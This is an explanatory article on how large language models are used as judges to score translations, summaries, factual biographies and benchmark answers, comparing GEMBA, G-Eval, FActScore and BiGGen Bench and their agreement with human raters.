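# G-Eval, GEMBA, FActScore and BiGGen Bench: how language models are used to score open-ended text

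## The four instruments and what it means to score text without a reference

GEMBA, G-Eval, FActScore and BiGGen Bench are four instruments that use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to score machine-written text. GEMBA scores translations. G-Eval scores summaries and conversational replies against a written criterion. FActScore measures the share of a text's stated facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. BiGGen Bench scores answers to 765 prompts, each with its own marking scheme. The GEMBA, G-Eval and FActScore papers date from 2023, and the BiGGen Bench conference paper dates from 2025.

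The judge model, sometimes called the evaluator LM, is the language model that does the scoring. The response model is the model or translation system whose output it scores. Using language models as judges spread quickly, and by October 2026 *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) described them as a standard tool for evaluating machine translation. The paper still used a version of GEMBA as one of its baselines, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge model.

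### Why one reference text is not enough

A multiple-choice test needs no judge because a script can compare the chosen letters with the answer key and count the matches. Free-form text has no such key, since many different answers are good. Suppose a professional has translated a sentence as "The committee postponed its decision until March". "The panel will not rule before March" means much the same but shares few words with that translation, while "The committee postponed its decision until May" is wrong although only one word differs.

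BLEU, the most widely used of the older measures for translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference text (a human-written or approved answer) and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, mainly counts how much of the reference's wording appears in the output. Both would score the output with the wrong date higher than the good paraphrase. In *The BIGGEN BENCH*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) call a satisfactory output that differs from the reference, such as this paraphrase, a false negative.

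Comparisons with human ratings show the weakness of these measures. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) compares nineteen measures by how often each put two translation systems in the same order as professional annotators did. BLEU came last, agreeing with the annotators on 70.8% of pairs, where guessing would get about half. For summaries, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports results on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people have rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three common variants of ROUGE had average rank correlations with those ratings of between 0.165 and 0.205, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

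A second collection in the same paper suggests that overlap measures do worse when a summary rewords its article. People rated these summaries only for consistency with the article. The rank correlation between ROUGE-2, a variant of ROUGE, and their ratings was 0.418 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, which stay close to the article's wording, but 0.083 on summaries from the XSum collection, which put the content into new words. Researchers kept using overlap measures out of habit. A 2022 count by Jungo Kasai and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that more than 60% of recent papers on text generation relied on BLEU or ROUGE alone.

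Other measures compare meanings instead of words. BERTScore turns the output and the reference into numerical representations and computes how close they are, while trained measures such as COMET learn from past human ratings. The trained ones in particular agree better with people. But Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*, criticize such measures as inflexible and narrow in the qualities they cover. Many also still need a reference text, which somebody has to pay to have written for a new task.

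A judge model scores text by following an instruction instead of comparing the text with a reference. The researcher describes in ordinary language what to look for and which scale to use, adds the text, and has the model return a verdict. Kocmi and Federmann tried this because a model that can translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. GPTScore, another method from 2023, uses the probability that the model would have produced the text as the score, rather than asking for a verdict, on the assumption that good text is more probable.

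A judge model can score a new quality with a new paragraph of instructions, whereas a trained measure might need a new set of human ratings. But the judge's score depends on the whole judging protocol, which consists of the judge model and its version, the prompt, the evidence in the prompt, the scale, the method of reading out and averaging the score, and the set of texts. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that constant model updates could produce inconsistent results across versions.

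### Two methods, a measure and a set of test prompts

G-Eval, GEMBA, FActScore and BiGGen Bench are different kinds of instrument, but people often list them together as if they were the same kind, which makes their scores easy to misread.

GEMBA, short for GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment, scores translations using a prompt template with blanks for the two languages, the source sentence and the translation. Anyone can fill the blanks with any text. A later version, GEMBA-MQM, has the judge model list errors instead of giving a score. *PISA-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test for models that handle images as well as text, used GEMBA-MQM to check its own translations and found no error in 66.3% to 76.9% of the examples, depending on the language.

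G-Eval is also a scoring method, but a more general one, because the user can supply the criterion. Liu and colleagues wrote criteria for summaries and for replies in a conversation, and had the judge model draft its own evaluation steps from them. The method would also accept a criterion for cover letters or recipes, but it is unclear whether those scores would be meaningful, because the evidence in the paper covers only summaries and conversational replies.

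FActScore is primarily a quantity, but the name can also refer to the software that estimates it or to the biography test. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines the quantity as the percentage of atomic facts in a text that a given knowledge source supports, where an atomic fact is a short statement carrying one piece of information. This definition doesn't require a machine judge, and the first FActScores came from paid human annotators, at about $4 per text. The paper then adds an automatic procedure that estimates what the annotators would have found. It also supplies test prompts, which insert a name into the request "Tell me a bio of", using 183 names for the human-checked part and another 500 for the automatic part.

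BiGGen Bench is a fixed set of 765 prompts covering 77 tasks and nine capabilities, including reasoning, planning, safety and the use of software tools. Each prompt comes with a reference answer and a rubric, which states a criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. In one prompt, a person who wears size 230 in sneakers plans to buy dress shoes in the same size, and the criterion is whether the response explains that sizes differ between brands and styles. A response model has to answer these prompts to get a BiGGen Bench score, so the benchmark can't be run on summaries that already exist. The judge model can be replaced, and Kim and colleagues used five.

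A BiGGen Bench score measures how well a model responds to a known set of items. GEMBA and G-Eval scores apply only to the texts the user chose to evaluate, so they mean little to a reader who doesn't know what those texts were.

### Four meanings of "reference-free"

Papers on judge models often present scoring without a reference as an advantage. Li and colleagues write scoring in general as *E = f(h, s, r)*, where *E* is the score, *f* is the scoring function, *h* is the text being scored, *s* is its source, and *r* is a set of reference texts. Scoring is reference-based if it uses *r* and reference-free if it doesn't.

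The four instruments fit this scheme unevenly. It has no separate letter for a written criterion or a rubric, so *f* has to include both. The letter *s* can mean anything from one sentence in Chinese to any supporting document that gives background to the text. Two instruments can therefore both omit *r* and still give the judge model very different information.

| Instrument | What the judge model receives | Reference text | Unit scored | Raw scale | Quality measured |
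|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA (single-score version, GEMBA-DA) | Source sentence, translation, names of the two languages | Optional | One segment, usually a sentence | 0 to 100 | Overall translation quality: meaning and grammar |
| G-Eval | Article and summary, or conversation, related fact and reply; the criterion and evaluation steps | None | One summary or reply, on one criterion | For example 1 to 5 for coherence of a summary, 1 to 3 for engagingness of a reply | Whatever the criterion names |
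| FActScore (automatic version with retrieval) | One atomic fact and passages from Wikipedia | None, but the passages decide the verdict | One atomic fact | True or False, then a percentage of facts | Factual precision |
| BiGGen Bench | Prompt, response, rubric, reference answer | Always | One response | Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | Whatever the rubric for that prompt describes |

For GEMBA, reference-free means that the prompt contains no human translation. Translation researchers call this setting quality estimation. Kocmi and Federmann use the same template as for scoring with a reference, but remove the reference and the words that refer to it. The judge model can still compare the translation with the source sentence, which helps only as far as the model understands the source language.

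G-Eval doesn't need a reference summary, but its prompt includes the article. The judge model has to compare the summary with the article to score consistency, but can score fluency mostly from the summary alone. To score a reply in a conversation, the model gets the conversation so far and an interesting fact that the reply is about.

The biographies in FActScore differ from both cases because the response model may have had no source. In the basic set-up, it writes from a one-line request. A retrieval program then finds passages in Wikipedia and places them before a single atomic fact and the question "True or False?". The judge model does not see the whole biography at this step. The passages resemble a reference text in that the verdict depends on outside writing, but the judge model checks only what the biography states, and the score does not account for what it leaves out.

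Min and colleagues also tried the procedure without retrieved passages, so that the judge model had to rely on what it had memorised in training. The versions with retrieval were consistently better. Without it, the estimates either were far from the human result or ranked the three tested response models in the wrong order. Scoring without a reference text therefore differs from scoring without evidence, which is much riskier when checking facts.

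BiGGen Bench is not strictly reference-free. The judge model's prompt includes what its instructions call "a reference answer that gets a score of 5". Unlike with BLEU, a response in quite different words can also earn top marks, because the reference serves as an example of a top-scoring answer and the judge model is told to grade strictly by the rubric. Judge models may still favour responses that resemble the example. Kim and colleagues' comparison of their rubrics with vaguer criteria cannot settle this, because even the prompt with the vaguest criteria contained the reference answer.

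Scoring a translation without a reference is probably less accurate, at least for single sentences. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports on a yearly competition between scoring methods. Large language models performed strongly at ranking whole translation systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them on individual segments. The paper's subtitle includes the words "References Still Help". The result is weaker evidence than a direct test would be, because the competing methods also differ in ways other than whether they use a reference.

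### How researchers express agreement with human raters

A judge model's score is useful only to the extent that it agrees with human opinion, or at least expert opinion. To check this, researchers collect human ratings of the same texts and compare them with the judge model's scores. They call this meta-evaluation, and they can do it at two levels. At the item level, they check whether the judge model and the raters agree about single outputs (in translation, single segments). At the system level, they average the scores given to each response model's outputs and check whether the judge model's averages agree with the raters' averages.

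Papers commonly report Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's correlation between a judge model's scores and human raters' scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other, so a judge model that marks every text exactly one point too high still gets a perfect correlation. Spearman's correlation compares only the rank order of the scores. Kendall's correlation compares texts in pairs and rises with the share of pairs in which the judge model and the raters score the same text higher. It needs a separate rule for ties, which are pairs in which both texts receive the same score. All three correlations run from −1, for exactly opposite scores or rankings, through 0, for no relation, to 1.

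The fourth figure, pairwise accuracy, also uses pairs, but usually pairs of whole systems. It is the share of pairs that the automatic score puts in the same order as human raters do. Random guessing gets about 50%, whereas it would give a correlation of about 0, so BLEU's 70.8% is less impressive than it looks.

A measure can look much better at one of the two levels than at the other. In the comparison by Kocmi and Federmann, BLEU ordered 70.8% of the system pairs correctly, but its Kendall correlation on single segments was only between 0.14 and 0.17. Averaging over many hundreds of sentences evens out many of the errors on individual ones. Such a measure may be good enough for choosing between two translation systems, but not for an editor who wants to know which sentences need repair.

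The four papers report different kinds of figures. Kocmi and Federmann report a pairwise accuracy over systems, which is 89.8% for GEMBA with a reference. Liu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.514 over single summaries for G-Eval, and Kim and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.623 over single responses for their best single judge model. The main figure Min and colleagues report is an error rate, the gap between the FActScore that the software estimates for a response model and the one from human annotators. It was below 2 percentage points for their best variants. The gap can be that small even when many verdicts on single facts are wrong, as long as the mistakes in one direction cancel those in the other.

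## Asking for a single score: GEMBA-DA

GEMBA-DA, the single-score version of GEMBA, is named after direct assessment, in which people score each translation from 0 to 100. Kocmi and Federmann adapted the prompt from the form that human raters filled in for WMT22, the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation. The conference runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for the measures that score them.

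### From prompt to system score

The prompt sets a continuous scale from zero, which means "no meaning preserved", to one hundred, which means "perfect meaning and grammar". After this instruction, the prompt gives the source sentence, the human reference if there is one, and the translation. It ends with "Score:", and the judge model fills in the number. The prompt contains no scored examples and does not describe what a translation scoring 60 or 80 would look like.

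Each segment goes to the judge model in a separate call, without the neighbouring sentences or a competing translation. A script then reads the score from the answer, keeping the first number if the model also explains its score. If the answer contains no valid score, the script repeats the call at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, until it gets a score within the scale. The score for a whole translation system is the plain average of its segment scores.

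The stronger models rarely needed retries. GPT-4 gave a valid DA score for every one of 106,758 translated segments, and Davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, failed on 53 without a reference. Curie, an older GPT-3 model, failed on 95,131 with one of the other prompts. Kocmi and Federmann also reran one Davinci-002 configuration at temperature zero, got the same answers and called the method mostly deterministic. They didn't repeat this test with other models, so the finding may not apply to them.

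GEMBA has three more prompts besides DA. The SQM (scalar quality metrics) prompt keeps the scale from 0 to 100 but labels points along it, such as "some meaning preserved". The stars prompt describes each rating from one to five stars and has the model choose one. The classes prompt has the model pick one of five labels, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect translation", which the script converts to the numbers 0 to 4. Each of the four prompts has a version with a reference and one without, for eight in total. All eight use the answer that the model writes, whereas G-Eval can weight the possible scores by their probabilities.

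### The test on WMT22 data

The WMT22 test set contains 54 sets of translations, each produced by a machine translation system or by humans, with about 106,000 segments in total. It covers English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, with texts from news, social media, conversations and online shops.

Professionals rated part of this material under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which annotators mark the type and severity of each translation error and a formula converts the marks into a score. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the formula usually deducted five points for a major error and one for a minor error, and that one person rated each segment. The ratings covered 1,315 source segments for each language pair with English as the source and 1,875 for Chinese to English.

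Using professional raters matters a good deal. When Freitag and colleagues checked the same measures against crowd workers' ratings of translations into English from six languages, BLEU agreed with the crowd on 65.3% of system pairs and the newer MetricX XXL on only 62.0%. They advise against using crowd workers' ratings.

GEMBA-DA with GPT-4 put 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as the professionals did when it had a reference, and 87.6% when it did not. MetricX XXL, which won the WMT22 competition, reached 85.0%, and BLEU reached 70.8%. Even without a reference, GPT-4, a general-purpose model given a one-sentence instruction, did slightly better than MetricX XXL, which uses a reference and is a 30-billion-parameter language model that its developers trained further on human ratings.

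Kocmi and Federmann do not state how many system pairs these percentages are based on, but the number is probably 274. A group of *n* systems makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives 13 to 15 systems per language pair for this data, and groups of 13, 14 and 15 make 78 + 91 + 105 = 274 pairs. The percentages fit that total: 246 of 274 is 89.8%, 240 is 87.6%, 233 is 85.0% and 194 is 70.8%. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) lists 14, 15 and 15 systems, which would make 301 pairs, but no whole number out of 301 rounds to 89.8%.

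So reference-free GEMBA-DA leads MetricX XXL by seven pairs, 240 to 233. Two other versions of MetricX in the full results of Freitag and colleagues' paper reached 86.5%, or 237 pairs, which would cut the lead to three. Kocmi and Federmann report no significance test for the difference. Freitag and colleagues warn that three language pairs give too few comparisons to separate many of the measures, and that eight measures had tied for first place a year earlier.

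The annotators also scored some of the paired systems almost equally. In English to German, two online translation systems had average penalties of 1.21 and 1.22 points per segment, while the weakest system had 2.82. Pairwise accuracy counts putting the two near-equal systems in the wrong order as heavily as ranking the weakest system above one of them, which is one reason Thompson and colleagues give for replacing it. The lead over BLEU is much safer, at 46 pairs, but the lead over the best trained measures is small enough that "about as good" is a fairer description than "better".

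### Why so many segments score 95

GEMBA-DA did worse on single segments. When it scored without a reference, its Kendall correlations with the annotators' scores were 0.31 for English to German, 0.40 for English to Russian and 0.41 for Chinese to English. MetricX XXL's correlations were 0.36, 0.42 and 0.43.

The likely cause is that GPT-4 used very little of the scale. Without a reference, 60.6% of its scores were 95, 14.1% were 100 and 13.0% were 90, so three values accounted for nearly nine in ten segments. Almost all the rest were also multiples of five. With a reference, 53.3% of the scores were still 95, which is little better for sorting sentences by quality.

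This clumping produces ties. When Deutsch and colleagues compared different systems' translations of the same segment, GEMBA with GPT-4 gave both translations the same score in 69.6% of pairs for English to German, 60.1% for English to Russian and 46.9% for Chinese to English. MetricX, which returns decimal numbers, tied on fewer than 1%.

Many of these ties may be correct, though. The professional annotators' scores tied on 42% to 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. The version of Kendall's correlation used at WMT22 gives no credit for a tie that the annotators share, so it probably understates GEMBA-DA's agreement with them somewhat. Clumping also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 gave fewer 95s with a reference, yet its correlations for Russian (0.36) and Chinese (0.38) were lower than without one.

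GEMBA-DA can separate systems even if it gives most segments a 95, because a system's average also depends on how often it gets other scores. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 segments. The first gets 95 on 620 of them, 100 on 150 and 80 on 230, for an average of 92.3. The second gets 95 on 600, 100 on 150 and 80 on 250, for an average of 92.0. Most comparisons between individual segments could be ties, but the second system has a lower average because 20 more of its segments score 80 instead of 95. Kocmi and Federmann found no ties between system averages.

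This also means the averages lie close together near the top of the scale. An average of 92 does not mean the system preserved 92% of the meaning. A difference of a few tenths between systems needs a significance test before anyone acts on it.

### How much the prompt and the model matter

Kocmi and Federmann tried nine GPT models. GPT-2 and Ada, the smallest, gave no usable answers. Babbage and Curie usually answered in roughly the right form, but their scores were close to random guesses. The method began to work with Davinci-002. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of all eight prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

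| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, with reference | GPT-3.5-turbo, without | GPT-4, with reference | GPT-4, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (0 to 100) | 86.5% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| SQM (0 to 100, named points) | 87.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Stars (1 to 5) | 89.4% | 84.3% | 91.2% | 89.1% |
| Classes (five labels) | 82.5% | 62.0% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

Results with the reference-free classes prompt varied the most between models. With GPT-4 it tied for the highest accuracy in the experiment, 91.2%, but with GPT-3.5-turbo the same prompt and translations gave 62.0%, which is 80 fewer correct pairs. On single segments, GPT-3.5-turbo's scores with this prompt had almost no correlation with human ratings (Kendall correlations between −0.01 and 0.03). The same model reached 86.9% accuracy with the reference-free DA prompt. A prompt that works well with one model therefore needs to be checked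 again against human ratings before it is used with another.

Small differences in the table matter less, because one system pair is worth 0.36 of a percentage point. SQM beats classes by 13 pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and a reference, but trails by a single pair with GPT-4. Kocmi and Federmann describe DA, their least constrained prompt, as the best, although two other prompts beat it with GPT-4. The 91.2% probably slightly overstates performance, because it is the highest result from dozens of combinations on one test set.

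For single segments, the best choice was SQM without a reference. Using GPT-4, it reached correlations of 0.36, 0.43 and 0.42, about level with MetricX XXL. The named points may have helped the model spread its scores, since the share of exact 95s fell to 49.4%. However, 22.8% of the scores were now 100.

Contamination is unlikely to explain the original results, because OpenAI put the end of its training data at September 2021 and the test set came out in December 2022. Later models may have been trained on the test set. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, recommend treating any published test data as possibly part of a closed model's training data.

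### Languages with less training data

German, Russian and Chinese are among the languages with the most text available for training, and Kocmi and Federmann expected worse results for languages with less. Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues tested this in *When LLMs Struggle* (2025), using the reference-free GEMBA prompt and four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, and from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala into English. The human score for each segment was the mean of at least three people's ratings from 0 to 100.

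OpenChat-3.5 was the best of the four judges. Its Spearman correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.15 for Telugu to 0.36 for Tamil for translations out of English, and from 0.42 for Sinhala to 0.57 for Estonian for translations into English. Llama-2-7B's correlations were close to zero for all five Indian target languages. CometKiwi, a measure that Ricardo Rei and colleagues had trained on human ratings for these languages, had correlations of 0.34 for Telugu, 0.64 for Tamil and 0.86 for Estonian.

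Sindhujan and colleagues also wrote a longer prompt that describes five score ranges, taken from the guidelines for human annotators. With OpenChat-3.5, it beat the GEMBA prompt on five of the eight language pairs and lost on Gujarati, Telugu and, narrowly, Hindi. Even the longer prompt gave much worse results than the trained models. But all four judges date from 2023 or early 2024 and are very small by current standards, so the low correlations may be due more to the models than to asking for a single score.

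A reference seems to help such small models. In *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024) ran GEMBA-style prompts on eight language pairs with six open models. Adding a reference raised OpenChat-3.5's Spearman correlation from 0.54 to 0.70 for Estonian to English and from 0.38 to 0.59 for Nepali to English. These references were corrected machine translations, which may make errors easier to spot than translations written from scratch would. The Llama-2 models often returned no valid score, and the researchers left those segments out of the correlations, which can make an unreliable judge look better than it is.

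Larger models also show signs of trouble. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compares automatic measures, including GEMBA-ESA, a later variant in which the judge model marks errors before it gives a score. The correlation between GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 and xCOMET, a trained measure, was 0.57 for Czech to Ukrainian but −0.01 for English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The organisers turned to chrF++, which counts overlapping characters and words, for Bhojpuri and Maasai.

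Disagreement between two measures does not show which one is wrong. On Bhojpuri, GEMBA-ESA scores from GPT-4.1 still had a correlation of 0.50 with those from another language model. This might mean that xCOMET was wrong or that the two language models made similar mistakes. Only human ratings for Bhojpuri can show which explanation is right.

### Longer inputs

GEMBA-DA scores each segment alone, so it can miss errors that depend on context. For example, the correct gender of a pronoun may depend on a noun two sentences earlier, which the judge model does not see. The professional annotators at WMT22 did have the surrounding text. The obvious remedy is to put the whole document into the prompt, and current models have ample room for it.

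Domhan and Zhu (2025) found in *Same evaluation, more tokens* that longer inputs can make the judge worse. They asked GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models to list the errors in translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. The models received the translations as single segments, whole documents and groups of five documents. Source and translation together averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads). The models found far fewer errors in the longer inputs than in the same text cut into segments, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked the translation systems less accurately.

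One possible reason is that models rarely write very long answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error list averaged about 300 tokens for a whole document, but about 1,000 in total when the model evaluated the document's segments separately. When Domhan and Zhu had the models give a score from 0 to 100 after the error list, the score still depended on length and did not improve the ranking of long translations, even though a score is equally short for any text. This is only indirect evidence about GEMBA-DA, because the models had already written an incomplete list of errors and might score differently when asked for a score alone.

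Showing the model the full document but having it judge one sentence at a time worked better. The number of errors it found became much more stable across lengths, and a score from 0 to 100 combined well with this method. Like GEMBA-DA, the method requires one call per sentence, but each call repeats the whole document. It also cannot penalize a translation for leaving out an entire sentence, since there is no translated sentence to judge. For that reason, Domhan and Zhu prefer further training where possible. They trained GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths, which also removed most of the length effect.

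## Written criteria and probability-weighted scores: G-Eval

GEMBA-DA gives the judge model little guidance on what a score should mean and accepts the number it returns, which with GPT-4 was usually 95. G-Eval instead gives the judge model a written criterion and a list of evaluation steps to read before it scores. The final score is an average of all the scores the model might have given, weighted by how likely each one was.

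### The criterion, the steps and the form

The user writes the opening of the prompt. For summaries, they tell the judge model that it will get one summary of a news article and must rate it on one quality, then give a criterion and a scale. Liu and colleagues define coherence, rated from 1 to 5, as "the collective quality of all sentences". Under their definition, a summary should build from sentence to sentence, not just heap up related information. Each quality has its own prompt, so rating a summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance takes four prompts.

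The judge model writes the next part of the prompt itself. The researchers give it the description and the criterion, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and it continues with a numbered list. For coherence, the steps GPT-4 wrote were to read the article and identify its key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then include this same list in the prompt for every summary. Liu and colleagues call it "auto chain-of-thought", after the practice of having a model reason in writing before it answers. The name is a little misleading, because the model writes the steps before it sees any summary and writes no reasoning about the summary it scores.

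The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)". The form has the word "Coherence:" followed by a blank, so the model should write a single digit next.

Evaluation steps that a model drafts need checking. In the steps for coherence, the judge looks for the article's key points, which is a question of relevance. The steps for the engagingness of a conversational reply end with a request for a brief explanation, although the form below them allows only a score. The steps are ordinary text, so a user can correct them by hand.

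### Weighting the scores by their probabilities

Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using the model's digit directly as the score. On some tasks, most of the scores are the same digit, such as 3. Models also tend to return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties.

G-Eval gets a finer score from the way a language model writes. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program then picks one. At the blank in the form, the probabilities of the digits show how strongly the model leans towards each score. G-Eval multiplies each allowed score *s* by its probability *p(s)* and adds up the results:

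*score = Σ p(s) × s*

The paper illustrates this with a summary whose weighted score is 2.59. The following invented probabilities give that result:

| Score *s* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability *p(s)* | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| *p(s) × s* | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 2.59 |

A judge that returned only its most probable score would give this summary a 3. It would also give a 3 to a second summary with the same probabilities in reverse order, even though that summary's weighted score is 3.41. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that taking the most probable score discards the shape of the distribution, so quite different assessments can produce the same number.

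The formula assumes that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. If the model put a tenth of its probability on something other than a digit, such as the word "The", the sum in the example would drop to 2.33. Dividing this sum by the total probability of the digits restores its original value.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available in 2023, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They sampled 20 answers per prompt at temperature 1, which draws each answer in proportion to its probability, and used each score's frequency as its estimated probability. The weighted score is therefore the average of the 20 sampled scores. Scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four criteria this way takes 128,000 sampled answers.

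The estimate is noisy. In the example, the variance of a single answer is the average of *s*² minus the square of the average score, or 7.45 − 6.71 = 0.74, which gives a standard deviation of 0.86. The standard error of an average of 20 answers is 0.86 / √20, or about 0.19. If another summary had a true weighted score of 2.80 and the same spread, the 20-answer averages would put the two in the wrong order more than one time in five. Halving the standard error would take 80 answers per summary. The noise matters much less when comparing whole systems, because the sampling error of the average over 100 summaries is about 0.02.

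### Agreement with human raters

SummEval has 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles. Liu and colleagues computed the correlation within each group of 16 and then averaged over the articles. With GPT-4 as the judge model, G-Eval reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 over the four qualities. The best earlier measure, UniEval, a much smaller model that evaluates a text by answering a series of questions about it, reached 0.474. Most of G-Eval's lead came from relevance (0.547 against 0.426), while on coherence the two were nearly equal (0.582 against 0.575). With GPT-3.5 as the judge model, G-Eval reached 0.401, below UniEval.

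G-Eval's lead was larger on Topical-Chat, which has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. Its average Spearman correlation was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, against 0.417 for UniEval. By Pearson's correlation, however, G-Eval with GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of UniEval, at 0.575 against 0.552, and UniEval did better on coherence and on groundedness, which is whether a reply uses the supplied fact. The paper's claim of a lead "by a large margin" therefore holds for Spearman's correlation but not for Pearson's.

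The third test, QAGS, covers only whether summaries are consistent with their articles. G-Eval with GPT-4 averaged 0.611, compared with 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 led clearly on the heavily reworded XSum summaries (0.537 against UniEval's 0.488). On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries it was level with BARTScore, an older measure based on how probable a text is (0.685 against 0.680). The prompt for this test has no numerical scale or evaluation steps, and the model only has to say whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. The result is therefore stronger evidence for GPT-4 as a judge of consistency than for the design of G-Eval.

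### How much each part contributes

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on SummEval with parts of the method removed. The bare prompt is an instruction to score the named quality from 1 to 5, without a detailed description, a criterion or steps. The averages in the last column of the table are recalculated from the four printed correlations.

| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average | Recomputed average |
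|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Without probabilities | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Without steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Bare prompt | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

UniEval's average is correct, but none of the four GPT-4 averages equals the mean of the values in its row. If the four values behind the well-known 0.514 are right, it should be 0.536. The 0.514 predates the conference version, since it also appears in the abstract of the preprint, which Liu and colleagues last revised in May 2023.

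Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, recalculated the correlations from the GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released. Their Kendall correlations average 0.437. The individual Kendall values in the G-Eval paper average 0.443, but its printed average is 0.418. This suggests that the printed averages are wrong and the individual values are roughly right. The check is imperfect because Chiang and Lee report that they could not reproduce the published numbers even with the official code, and that the released fluency scores came from a prompt without the evaluation steps.

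With the averages recomputed, the bare prompt is 0.07 below full G-Eval instead of the 0.035 in the printed averages, which puts it just below UniEval rather than above it. Adding the description and the criterion to the bare prompt raises the average by about 0.05, and adding the steps raises it by another 0.016. Leaving the probabilities out of full G-Eval lowers the average by about 0.016. Most of G-Eval's advantage over simply asking GPT-4 for a score thus seems to come from the description and the criterion, which a person writes.

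Removing the probabilities lowered the average Spearman correlation but raised the average Kendall correlation from 0.418 to 0.446 (from 0.443 to 0.462 when recomputed). Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which Kendall's correlation counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. A judge that gives whole numbers leaves close pairs tied, so it risks an error only on pairs that are easier to rank.

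For example, suppose human raters tied none of 100 pairs of summaries. Whole-number scores tie 40 of the pairs, order 50 correctly and order 10 wrongly. Weighted scores give the same order for those 60 pairs and also order the 40 tied pairs, 24 correctly and 16 wrongly. A common version of Kendall's correlation is 0.52 for the whole-number scores and 0.48 for the weighted scores, even though the weighted scores order more pairs correctly. Spearman's correlation, in which tied summaries share an average rank, was slightly higher for the weighted scores.

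With GPT-3.5, the weighting raised Spearman's correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 and Kendall's from 0.317 to 0.320. Liu and colleagues had exact token probabilities for that model, but for GPT-4 they had to estimate them from only 20 samples. Sampling noise puts some pairs of texts with close scores in random order, which may explain part of the drop in Kendall's correlation for GPT-4.

### Do the self-written steps help?

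Chiang and Lee tested the steps separately, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT as the judge model. On SummEval, adding the steps raised Pearson's correlation from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, raised it less for consistency and relevance, and lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. All four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311 and made no significant difference for three other qualities. Chiang and Lee think the likely reason for these mixed results is that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

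Restricting the output to a bare score mattered more. Chiang and Lee dropped the steps and had ChatGPT analyse each summary in writing before rating it. The correlation rose from 0.450 with the G-Eval prompt to 0.635 for coherence, and from 0.370 to 0.537 for consistency. Having the model rate first and explain afterwards also helped, which is harder to account for, since a model can't base a rating on an explanation it hasn't written yet. They guess that a model told to explain its rating picks one that is easier to justify.

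They also found that the released fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, whereas the human raters had used 1 to 5 and rather different criteria. In their tests, this kind of mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when ChatGPT analysed the text before scoring it, probably because it then followed the written criteria more closely. A judge model that follows instructions well will match human raters only if both have the same instructions.

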